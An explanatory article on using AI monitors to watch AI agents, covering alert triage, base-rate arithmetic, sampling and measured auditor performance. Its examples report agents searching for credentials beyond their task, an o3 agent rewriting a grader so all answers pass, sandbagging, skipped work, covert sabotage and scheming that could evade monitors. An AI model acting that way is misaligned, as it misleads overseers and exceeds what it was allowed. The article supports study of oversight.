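# Human Review of AI-Generated Alerts and the Case for Using AI to Monitor AI Systems

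## What monitors watch and what reviewers do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a company's files. A session is one run of an agent on one task, including everything it wrote, read and did. A company can easily run more sessions than its staff can watch, so it uses other software, called a monitor, to examine them. An alert is a monitor's report that a particular piece of activity may need attention. Many monitors are themselves AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such models to track AI systems during training, testing and deployment.

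### One alert, from log to response

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test, gets an "access denied" error from a database, and issues a command to print a credentials file in the developer's home directory. The software around the agent logs that command with the time, the session and the developer's request.

The monitor compares the new log entry with the request. The developer never mentioned a credentials file, and agents rarely need one to repair a test, so the monitor raises an alert that contains the command, a link to the session and a one-sentence explanation.

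The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts to close, which to investigate and in what order. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) treats this as a choice of which failures to address first, who should address them and how urgently. It adapts a method from aerospace, car making and medical devices that rates each failure by severity, probability and exposure, and it reserves human review for severity levels 1 and 2. In the invented case, severity depends on what the credential gives access to. In Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026), the security vendor Sysdig likewise treats an agent reading a test credential as noise and one reading the key to production (the live systems that customers use) as an incident.

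If the triage step cannot determine which it is, it escalates the alert, passing it to a more thorough check or to a person. A reviewer who opens the session could find either of two explanations for the same log entry. The project's own instructions may require anyone who runs the tests to load a password from that file, and the password may open a throwaway test database. In that case, the reviewer closes the alert as false and may add an exception so that it does not come back. Alternatively, the file may hold the production key, with nothing in the request covering its use. The reviewer then stops the session, replaces the key, searches the logs for any sign that the agent used it, and tells the developer.

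Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes a similar real incident in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic built a classifier (a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block") to stop actions of that kind. But auto mode lets plain file reads skip the classifier because they change nothing on the machine. If an agent had opened the invented credentials file with its ordinary reading tool, it would not have triggered an alert from that classifier. Someone therefore has to decide which actions a monitor examines before asking how well it judges them.

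### Unusual activity and harmful activity

An anomaly is activity that departs from what is usual, whether or not it is harmful. The agent's loading of a test password was anomalous but harmless. Harmful activity that looks normal is more troublesome. Anthropic describes "overeager" agents that understand the user's goal and try to serve it, but go further than the user would approve. Their reasoning isn't hostile, and each step looks like sensible problem-solving. For example, a command that sends code to a shared repository can be routine work or a leak, depending only on whether the repository is private or public.

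Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, gives more examples in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*. He expects current monitors to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination that shows only across a group of agents, and the use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. An agent can also gain access to one system after another until it does far more than anyone approved. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," he told the newspaper. A monitor that only looks for departures from an agent's usual behaviour has no such boundary. Setting one requires a statement of what the agent may do on the task, which many organisations have never written.

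Four quantities describe how well a monitor separates bad sessions from harmless ones. In the symbols below, P means probability and the vertical bar means "given".

| Term | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all sessions that really contain the behaviour sought | P(bad) |
| Recall | share of truly bad sessions that the monitor flags | P(alert \| bad) |
| False-alarm rate | share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags | P(alert \| harmless) |
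| Precision | share of alerts that are correct | P(bad \| alert) |

Recall and precision are easy to confuse. Someone worried about missed incidents wants to know the recall, while a reviewer with a queue of alerts cares about precision.

Anthropic has published figures for its classifier that show how recall and the false positive rate are measured. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, so its recall was 83%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, a few more misses would noticeably lower the recall figure. Both rates are also per action, and a session with hundreds of actions has hundreds of chances for a false alarm. Precision can't be calculated from these two rates alone because it also depends on the base rate. When bad sessions are rare, most alerts can be false even from a good monitor.

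### The five kinds of evidence

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists four things a developer can give a monitor: the agent's outputs, actions, chain of thought and neural activations. Computer security adds a fifth, network and operating system logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well such evidence lets an observer tell what a system is doing.

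Outputs are what the agent delivers at the end, such as repaired code, a report, or an answer. They are easy to collect and are what the user wanted, but they don't show how the agent produced them. A passing test looks the same whether or not the agent borrowed a production key to make it pass. Faults in the output itself can also stay hidden. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents on coding tasks that contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected the results but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied considerably.

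Tool calls record the agent's commands, with their arguments and targets. Anthropic feeds its classifier only these and the user's messages. It removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes the results that tools return because an attacker can hide instructions in them. When the company put both back, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases. When it left only the tool calls, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Even with the user's messages included, some context is missing. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the record doesn't show whether the agent looked the identifier up or made it up. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AI Security Institute that draws on interviews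 with 25 experts, describes monitoring of actions alone as a minimum. It works where the harmful act is obviously incriminating, which much overeager behaviour is not.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. It can show why an agent opened the credentials file, which a tool call cannot. Taylor and colleagues rate it the most informative signal available today, and *Monitoring Monitorability* reports experiments in which monitors that could read the trace outperformed monitors that saw only actions. It also found that a weak monitor watching a stronger agent gains more from extra computing time when it can read the trace. But a trace does not record all the computation behind an action, and an agent may do something harmful without writing anything that reveals it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*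 (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, cautions that monitoring traces misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as training methods change.

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on activations, the numbers inside a model as it runs. It can pick up a pattern associated with, say, deception without relying on what the model writes. Probes need so little compute that they can run on a great deal of traffic, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts them at the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring. A probe produces only a score, which gives a reviewer little to investigate. Only whoever runs the model can use a probe, because a business that rents a closed model over the internet receives outputs and tool calls but no activations. Taylor and colleagues consider simple probes ready for some production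 uses, but they consider more ambitious methods of reading a model's internals too immature for broad use where safety depends on them.

Network and system logs come from outside the agent. They show which programs ran, which files they opened and which machines they contacted, whatever the agent's own log contains. This independence matters because Arora lists altered activity logs among the things that monitors miss. Help Net Security reports that Sysdig counted about seven running processes for each action an agent logged. That is a vendor's early figure for its own product, but the gap is plausible, since one command often starts several programs. However, network and system logs don't record what the developer asked for. A system log can establish that a process read the credentials file at 14:02, but not whether the request called for it. Network logs alone would miss the read, because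 nothing left the machine.

### Four arrangements under one name

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, which is noticing that something is wrong, and intervention, which is doing something about it. Organisations split these between people and software in at least four ways.

A person can approve every action before it runs. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to hand approvals to its classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. That rate alone proves little, since most commands are safe. Stronger evidence comes from the company's experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused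 it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product that this result favours. The testers also worked in a mock environment where a wrong click endangered nothing of theirs. Engineers guarding their own systems would probably do better, but they would have to do several times better for their review to look like a dependable check. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its single actions. The comparison is loose because people can reject a plan as a matter of taste, but it fits the idea that attention fades under a stream of small requests. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely made up for this by watching the agents work, perhaps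 because they gave them small tasks and could check the results afterwards.

A person can read a random sample of sessions instead of the ones a monitor flags. Someone who reads 2% of sessions will see, on average, 2% of the bad ones, so sampling is a poor way to catch any particular incident. It works well for finding what the monitor misses, because the monitor does not affect which sessions are chosen. A sample can therefore reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for, and reviewers can use it to estimate the base rate of bad sessions, which they cannot do from alerts alone. OpenAI uses random sampling between two automated checks, sending a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag to the next check anyway, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

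A person can instead review only alerts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that if every action gets the same depth of review, the work grows with the number of actions, and a fixed staff can give each one less and less attention. It cites a 2025 study in which sending selected cases to people raised recall by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The argument's author has not measured reviewers' time or the defects they miss, and calls the saving in attention a design claim. Reviewers also never see what the monitor fails to flag, so if the monitor has 83% recall, even perfect reviewers would miss 17% of the bad cases.

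Finally, software can stop the action first and leave the person to review it afterwards. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that flags anomalies while the agent works, then either halts it or calls in a person. It is needed more when the stakes are higher, the action is harder to undo, or the agent's design allows it more freedom. In Anthropic's version, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the software calls in a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. Most individual refusals therefore never reach a reviewer while the agent is working.

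A company could truthfully use the phrase "human oversight" for any of these four arrangements. When a person approves every action, that person both notices problems and intervenes. Someone who reads random samples notices few problems and intervenes late. People who review alerts rely on software to detect problems but still decide what to do. If software blocks actions before anyone reviews them, it also makes the first decision, and this arrangement deserves to be called human oversight only if someone reads the record afterwards and can change the rules. The phrase also leaves open whether the oversight works. *Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes between the oversight people believe they are exercising, what they actually do, and whether it catches anything.

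Anyone who runs agents therefore has to decide who or what should do the detecting, and what people should do with the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares automated monitors. Fixed rules can come with formal guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure, while a monitor that is itself an agent shares the weaknesses of the agents it watches and may need a monitor of its own. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource and weighs the delay and distraction of each interruption against the risk of an irreversible error. The reviewer with the credentials alert has to decide how long to spend on one line of a log, and whether to stop the agent in the meantime.

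## Why most alerts can be false

How long the reviewer should spend on the credentials alert depends partly on the monitor's precision, which a company can calculate from the other three rates.

### From three rates to precision

Suppose a monitor examines each session once and either flags it or doesn't. A correct alert requires a bad session and a flag, so the share of all sessions that produce one is the base rate multiplied by the recall. A false alert requires a harmless session and a flag, so its share is one minus the base rate, multiplied by the false-alarm rate. Precision is correct alerts divided by all alerts:

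precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. It turns P(alert | bad), which a developer can measure in tests, into P(bad | alert).

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad. Its monitor has a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 98 of the 100 bad sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 98 of the 10,097 alerts are correct, a precision of about 1%. At ten minutes an alert, reviewing them all takes about 1,680 hours a day, or a full working day for 210 people.

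Even a monitor that caught all 100 bad sessions would have a precision of about 1%, because harmless sessions vastly outnumber bad ones and produce nearly all the alerts. For half its alerts to be correct, the original monitor could flag only 98 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. The queue would then shrink to 196 alerts, which would take about 33 hours to review.

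Even so, an alert from the original monitor carries a lot of information. A session picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, while a flagged one has a chance of about 1 in 103. Someone who read 10,097 random sessions would expect to find one bad session, compared with 98 if they read the same number of flagged sessions.

The absence of an alert is much harder to interpret. Only 2 of the 989,903 unflagged sessions are bad, but bad sessions are so rare that a monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 99.99% of all sessions. The working monitor's overall accuracy is lower, at 99%. A vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" is therefore almost no evidence of how well a monitor detects rare events.

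### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security ran into this problem decades ago with intrusion detection systems, which search computer logs for signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate limits these systems more than their ability to recognise attacks does. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare a condition is when judging what a positive result means. He illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

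Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer, who also had other duties. Each day the site produced 1,000,000 log records and had two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an intrusion. Even if the system detected every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At that rate, 58% of alarms would still be genuine if detection fell to 70%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would face about 100 false alarms and two real ones a day.

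Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors, which look for known attack patterns, came close to what the site needed, but in the largest test detection fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems. Axelsson left open whether detectors could ever meet the requirement, and thought that proving they couldn't would take as much work as proving they could.

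The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, as does Axelsson's advice to judge false alarms against the expected number of bad events. In the invented company, even a 1% false-alarm rate across a million sessions produces about a hundred false alerts for every bad session.

His base rate may not carry over to AI agents. He called his probabilities subjective, and he expected logs to grow faster than attacks, which would make intrusions an ever smaller share of the records. With agents, the misbehaviour can come from the agent itself. Every extra session is another opportunity for it, so the base rate need not fall as usage grows.

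Some behaviours are already common. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents running on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models reached their answers without doing the work on roughly one run in eight, and agents running on GPT-Sol did so on half. The researchers checked by hand every run the detector had flagged for this on Sonnet (14 runs) and GPT-Sol (49 runs), and every flag was correct. In a separate test on planted cases, the detector flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing the agent had done supported the answer, and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 in which the agent's code had produced the answer.

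With those two rates, the formula gives a precision of about 96% if half the runs are bad, but about 0.2% if 1 run in 10,000 is bad. The samples are small, but better estimates of the two rates would not remove a gap that size. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two AI judges agreed that more than half its runs contained reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Precision measured on a set like that will also be far higher than in ordinary work.

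Agents also make it harder to decide what to count. Axelsson grouped ten log records into one event and called the choice of unit an unsolved problem. Anthropic's classifier has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action. If its errors were independent, a harmless session of 100 actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. The errors probably cluster, so the real chance should be lower.

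Even counting by session can mislead. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues point out that in settings such as misuse campaigns and covert sabotage, some failures become visible only when an auditor compares several agent logs, or traces. If each session in a campaign looks harmless on its own, the monitor's recall on single sessions is a poor guide to its chance of finding the campaign.

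Harmless sessions also differ in whether the agent succeeds or honestly fails at its task. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms separately for these two groups and finds that a more capable monitor better distinguishes cheating from honest failure, though it compared only three monitors on a narrow task. If honest failures do trigger more false alarms than honest successes, an outage that makes thousands of agents fail at once could flood reviewers with false alarms even if the monitor hasn't changed.

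### The threshold and a fixed number of reviewers

Many monitors score each session and raise an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad sessions but also flags more harmless ones.

Some monitors use a counting rule as their threshold. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an AI auditor labels actions benign, suspicious or malicious, and one malicious label or three suspicious ones count as a detection. Requiring only two suspicious labels would lower the threshold. The auditor detected 81.5% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones.

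The researchers then added rules that decide when to call the auditor. After tuning, the system detected 72.8% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 5.9% of safe ones, while processing less than a third as much text. These changes lowered both recall and the false-alarm rate, but they involved more than moving a threshold. Before tuning, the same design detected only 37.0% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 13.2% of safe ones. A poorly designed monitor can therefore do worse on both measures, and moving its threshold won't fix that.

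The best threshold depends on how many alerts people can read. Suppose the invented company has 100 hours of review time a day, enough for 600 alerts, and its reviewers pick alerts at random when they can't read them all. The table shows three possible settings of the company's monitor.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Precision | Bad sessions reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
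| Low | 98% | 1% | 10,097 | 1% | 6 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 1,080 | 7% | 44 |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 150 | 33% | 50 |

The low threshold has the highest recall, but it leads reviewers to the fewest bad sessions because they don't read 92 of the 98 correct alerts. The high threshold leaves them time for another 450 reviews. The company would do best with a threshold between the middle and high settings that produces 600 alerts, the number reviewers have time to read.

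If the scores rank sessions well, reviewers could get the same result from a low threshold by starting with the highest scores. The number of alerts they can read would then set the real cut-off. When the company reports how much it catches, it should count only the alerts above that cut-off, since unread alerts don't help anyone.

The number of alerts people can review may be very small. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week in the company's layered monitoring of its internal coding agents, after earlier stages have filtered the material. If the thirty were raw alerts with a precision of 1%, reviewers would see a genuine case about once every three weeks. This is the practical reason for screening alerts in layers before involving a person.

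A company also doesn't have to act on every alert immediately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same base-rate problem: acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. When an alert concerns an AI agent, waiting makes sense if further evidence is likely to arrive before serious harm does, but it makes very little sense if the agent's next command could delete a database.

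### How well AI models audit agent logs

Measured false-alarm rates for agent monitors are well above 1 in 10,000. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026), a pilot study, tested five AI models as auditors of agent logs: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google. The researchers also tried Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to classify the logs. They kept their instructions close to the original test's so that the results would be comparable.

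That original test came from METR (2025), whose MALT dataset contains 10,919 logs of agents working on software and research problems. People checked 2,690 of them and found 1,014 harmless runs and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. METR concentrated on reward hacking and sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky actions that agents took for ordinary users.

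The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system that solved a programming problem. The model noticed that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and changed the scoring function so that every answer passed. All the auditors that reviewed the case recognised this as reward hacking.

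METR's earlier results suggest why the two behaviours differ. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the code the agent writes. A monitor depends much more on the agent's reasoning trace to detect sandbagging, which often leaves no such evidence.

The sandbagging result also rests on artificial cases. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage its work, then used another model to remove passages in which the agent mentioned those instructions. METR warns that many of the prompted examples are obvious. On subtler material, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports much weaker results. Its test contained 33 ways of sabotaging research, with half credit for a partial identification. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.1%, GPT-6 Astra 32.6% and people with AI assistance 21.9%, although the study was too small to establish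 that the models outperformed the people. Auditors had to identify the method of sabotage, which is harder than flagging a session, but their scores still suggest that a recall of 98% is optimistic for an agent that conceals what it is doing.

METR says the label frequencies in MALT should not be used as a base rate. The researchers searched for suspicious runs and deliberately produced many others. Of the checked logs, 62% are bad, so a monitor with a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a precision of about 97% on these logs. On the invented company's million daily sessions, the same monitor would find 85 bad sessions and raise about 50,000 false alerts.

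The checked logs also could not show that a monitor had reached a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Even if it raised no false alarms on all 1,014 harmless runs, that would support only the claim that its rate was below about 0.3%. To show a rate below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. MALT also has 8,229 presumed harmless runs that nobody checked, but METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which is far too many to measure a rate of 0.01%.

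Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is on average. The second use works because a company that knows its monitor's error rates can correct for them:

estimated base rate = (share of sessions flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

The correction works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. Suppose the invented company believes its false-alarm rate is 1% when it is really 1.01%. Most tests would miss an error that small, but the hundred or so extra false alerts would make the company estimate 2 bad sessions in 10,000 instead of 1.

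### Three things called a false positive

The arithmetic so far does not distinguish between kinds of false alert, but reviewers use "false positive" for three different situations that need different remedies.

The first is a monitor error, where the alert describes something that didn't happen. For example, the agent opens a help page about credentials, and the monitor reports that the agent has read a password. Developers can fix such errors with a better model, clearer instructions, more evidence or examples of the mistake. A higher alert threshold may also help if the monitor gives these cases low scores.

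In the second situation, the monitor correctly detects an activity, but the activity is harmless. The agent did load a password, because the project's instructions told it to. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes such alerts in corporate security and calls them "benign triggers". In its sample of 1,247 alerts, 433 came from a rule that fires when someone logs in successfully to a mail server. Each of these alerts correctly reported a login, and none of the logins was part of an attack.

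A more intelligent monitor with the same log may be no better at closing these alerts, because the log doesn't contain the missing fact. The remedy is to supply local context, such as the project's instructions or a record of which databases are disposable. Tsegai and colleagues found that using context poorly can also be dangerous. AI agents often dismissed real attacks after a search returned no records, as if an empty result proved that the activity was harmless.

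Their own system required stronger evidence before closing an alert. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while each of five simpler approaches missed at least 40.4%. It sent more alerts to analysts (18.4%, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others), but about 95% of the alerts it sent were real attacks. However, attacks made up 18% of the sample, and a live queue with a much smaller share of attacks would be a harder test.

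A company can also narrow what the monitor looks for. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives its monitor examples of reward hacking and tells it not to flag mere inspection, harmless setup or honest training. Exceptions for a particular file or command also narrow the search, but they can hide real problems. If a file is exempted because it holds a test password, and someone later puts a production key in it, the exception will hide that alert too. An exception should therefore name the project and the purpose, and it should expire.

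The third situation is a real but trivial violation. For example, a developer tells an agent not to touch a configuration file, and the agent corrects a spelling mistake in a comment in the file. The monitor correctly reports that the agent broke the rule, but nobody needs to stop work over it. The company can assign such cases a low severity and count them weekly, correct the agent's behaviour, or change the rule if it forbids something nobody minds. Training the monitor to treat these violations as harmless would be a mistake, because a more serious breach of the same rule may look very similar.

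The precision a company reports depends on how it counts these cases. A monitor might raise 100 alerts, of which 40 are monitor errors, 35 are correct detections of harmless activity, 20 are trivial violations and 5 are serious violations. Precision is 5% if only serious violations count and 25% if all violations do. It is 60% if an alert counts as correct whenever the monitor described the activity accurately. Removing every monitor error would still leave reviewers with 60 alerts, 55 of which would not need urgent attention.

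Sometimes a correct alert is counted as false because the answer key is wrong. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted one rule violation in the log of a financial agent and asked AI auditors to find it. Planting it accidentally created a second violation, an edit that nobody had recorded. Auditors that reported the edit lost marks for a false positive until the researchers found the mistake and rescored the answers. A developer who had used the original marks to improve a monitor would have trained it to ignore a real problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues for analysing false positives as deeply as true ones. A company with 10,000 false alerts a day can do this only for a sample, reading each alert closely and recording which kind it is.

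## The argument from scale: too much activity for people to read

A company could avoid false alerts altogether by having people read every session themselves. The case for AI monitors usually begins by ruling this out, and it has four premises:

1. Agents produce more activity than people can read.
2. Reading a small random sample misses rare, serious events.
3. AI monitors detect such events well enough.
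4. AI monitors cost little enough to run on everything.

The argument's conclusion is that AI should do the detecting. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) make a version of it in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, though they warn that few organisations are equipped to act on it yet. Investors seem to accept the argument. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with monitoring agents.

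### How much there is to read

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the time agents spend working for the company's research organisation with the time its people work. Before June 2026 the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August it had reached 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, spread across agents running at the same time, and cautions that the ratio doesn't mean 3.1 times as much research. Running time matters for oversight because an agent can do damage even in an hour when it produces nothing useful. But running time overstates the amount of reading, since an agent writes nothing while it waits for a program to finish.

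If a person could read a log five times as fast as an agent produces it, reading the logs from one researcher's agents would take about five hours a day. At ten times the speed, it would take two and a half. A company could have people read all the logs, but it would give up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company's monitor examined tens of millions of sessions in five months. Even 10 million would average about 67,000 a day. At ten minutes each, reading one day's sessions would take about 1,400 people a full working day, and a session that contains hours of work would probably take longer to read.

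People do see some of this activity without reading logs. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But those people were mostly trying to get the task finished, so they had little reason to step in when an agent was making good progress by improper means.

The first premise also depends on the size of the organisation. It holds for the large AI developers but not for many of their customers. A firm that runs 20 sessions a day could read them all in under three and a half hours. It may have good reason to, because agents increasingly change things as well as look things up. Srikumar and Nguyen report that, between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

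### What a random sample misses

Suppose a large pool of sessions contains ten bad ones, and a reviewer reads a random 1% of the pool. Each bad session has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A reviewer who reads a 1% sample of the pool sees no bad sessions about nine times out of ten. The reviewer would have to read 6.7% of the pool for an even chance of seeing at least one, and about 26% for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad session on sight. A reviewer who recognises only half of them has about a 5% chance of finding one in a 1% sample.

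With the high alert threshold, the invented company's reviewers saw 50 of the day's 100 bad sessions. If they had spent the day on 600 random sessions instead, they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one.

Sampling is much better at catching recurring behaviour than one-off incidents. If ten bad sessions happen every day and reviewers read a fresh 1% of sessions each day, they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad session within a month. On average they find the first after about ten days, when roughly a hundred have taken place. That delay is tolerable for a fault that the company can train out of its agents. But if a single session deletes a customer's records, there is only a 1% chance that it falls into the sample, however many days the reviewers continue.

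The company could also sample unevenly. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes work heavily and the rest lightly, so that an agent running compliance checks on loans gets more attention than one summarising meetings. This can greatly improve the chance of finding a bad session. If eight of the ten bad sessions fall among the 5% of sessions that can reach production systems, a reviewer who draws the whole 1% sample from that group reads a fifth of it and has about an 83% chance of seeing at least one of the eight. The reviewer would still see fewer than two of them on average, and the method works only if the company correctly guesses where the bad sessions will be.

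Srikumar and Nguyen point to network engineers, who began sampling when there was too much traffic to log in full and might record only 1 packet in 1,000. Sampling is less suited to monitoring AI agents. A large data transfer consists of many thousands of packets, so a thin sample will contain some of them, but an agent can cause an incident with one command, which the sample could easily miss.

Another drawback of random sampling is that it makes people read the conversations of colleagues and customers who have done nothing wrong. According to Tarre, OpenAI argues that its monitor limits this by showing people only the sessions that look problematic.

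### What OpenAI's alerts say about detection

The monitor OpenAI described in March 2026 uses its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read each session in full, including the reasoning trace and tool results, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity. Tarre reports that about 1,000 sessions raised alerts of moderate severity in five months, and that many of those came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI staff tested the system by provoking misbehaviour. No real session raised an alert at the highest level, which covers conduct such as coherent scheming.

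A thousand alerts in at least 10 million sessions is at most 1 alert per 10,000 sessions, so even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate at that severity could hardly have been higher than 1 in 10,000. The invented company needed about that rate for half its alerts to be correct. It comes to roughly seven alerts a day, which a small team can read carefully, though any lower-severity alerts would add to the load. The rate is still impressive for a monitor running on real work, but a monitor can also produce few alerts because it misses things it should flag.

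OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found further incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. It offers this as evidence that the monitor doesn't miss much. But this is a weak test of recall, because the misbehaviour employees notice and report is likely to be blatant, which is also the easiest kind for a monitor to detect.

Suppose 100 sessions are bad, 20 of them obviously and 80 subtly, and employees report 15 of the obvious ones. A monitor that flags all 20 obvious cases and 20 of the subtle ones catches every case the employees reported and 25 they didn't. This monitor would match OpenAI's description exactly with a recall of 40%.

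If employees' reports were a random sample of all bad sessions, the share that the monitor also flagged would be a fair estimate of its recall. Biologists estimate fish populations similarly, by checking how many fish in a second catch carry tags from the first. Their method is inaccurate when some fish are easier to catch both times. In the same way, the recall estimate would be too high if the bad sessions that employees notice are also easier for the monitor to detect. Even with a random sample, the estimate would be uncertain if there were few reports. If there were ten and the monitor flagged them all, it could still be missing about a quarter of bad sessions.

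The absence of alerts at the highest level has the same weakness. If the monitor catches half of all scheming, then zero such alerts in 10 million sessions makes it unlikely that more than about 1 session in 1.7 million involves scheming. If it catches 1%, the limit rises to about 1 in 33,000. If an agent schemes well enough to always evade the monitor, the result sets no limit.

Random sampling can't reliably show how much a monitor misses either. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is bad and the monitor catches 80% of the bad ones, about 1 in 50,000 unflagged sessions is bad. A person who read 10,000 unflagged sessions would probably find no bad ones. The remaining option is to plant bad sessions, so that the tester knows how many there are. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much its monitor misses in open-ended real work, and that doing so would take more red-teaming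 and targeted tests. It reports a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but says the test is easier for the monitor than real deployments in several respects.

Monitors have done worse on harder tests, such as Hall and Thompson's on sandbagging. In September 2026, the safety research group Apollo Research attacked Codex auto-review, a monitor for OpenAI's coding agent. Apollo's *AI Agent Monitoring* says that the group found vulnerabilities and is working with OpenAI to reduce them. Apollo also sells its own monitor, and its *Announcing Watcher Live* claims that the product catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags under 1% of harmless tool calls. Both figures come from the company selling the product, and the second is a rate per call, so the rate per session will be higher.

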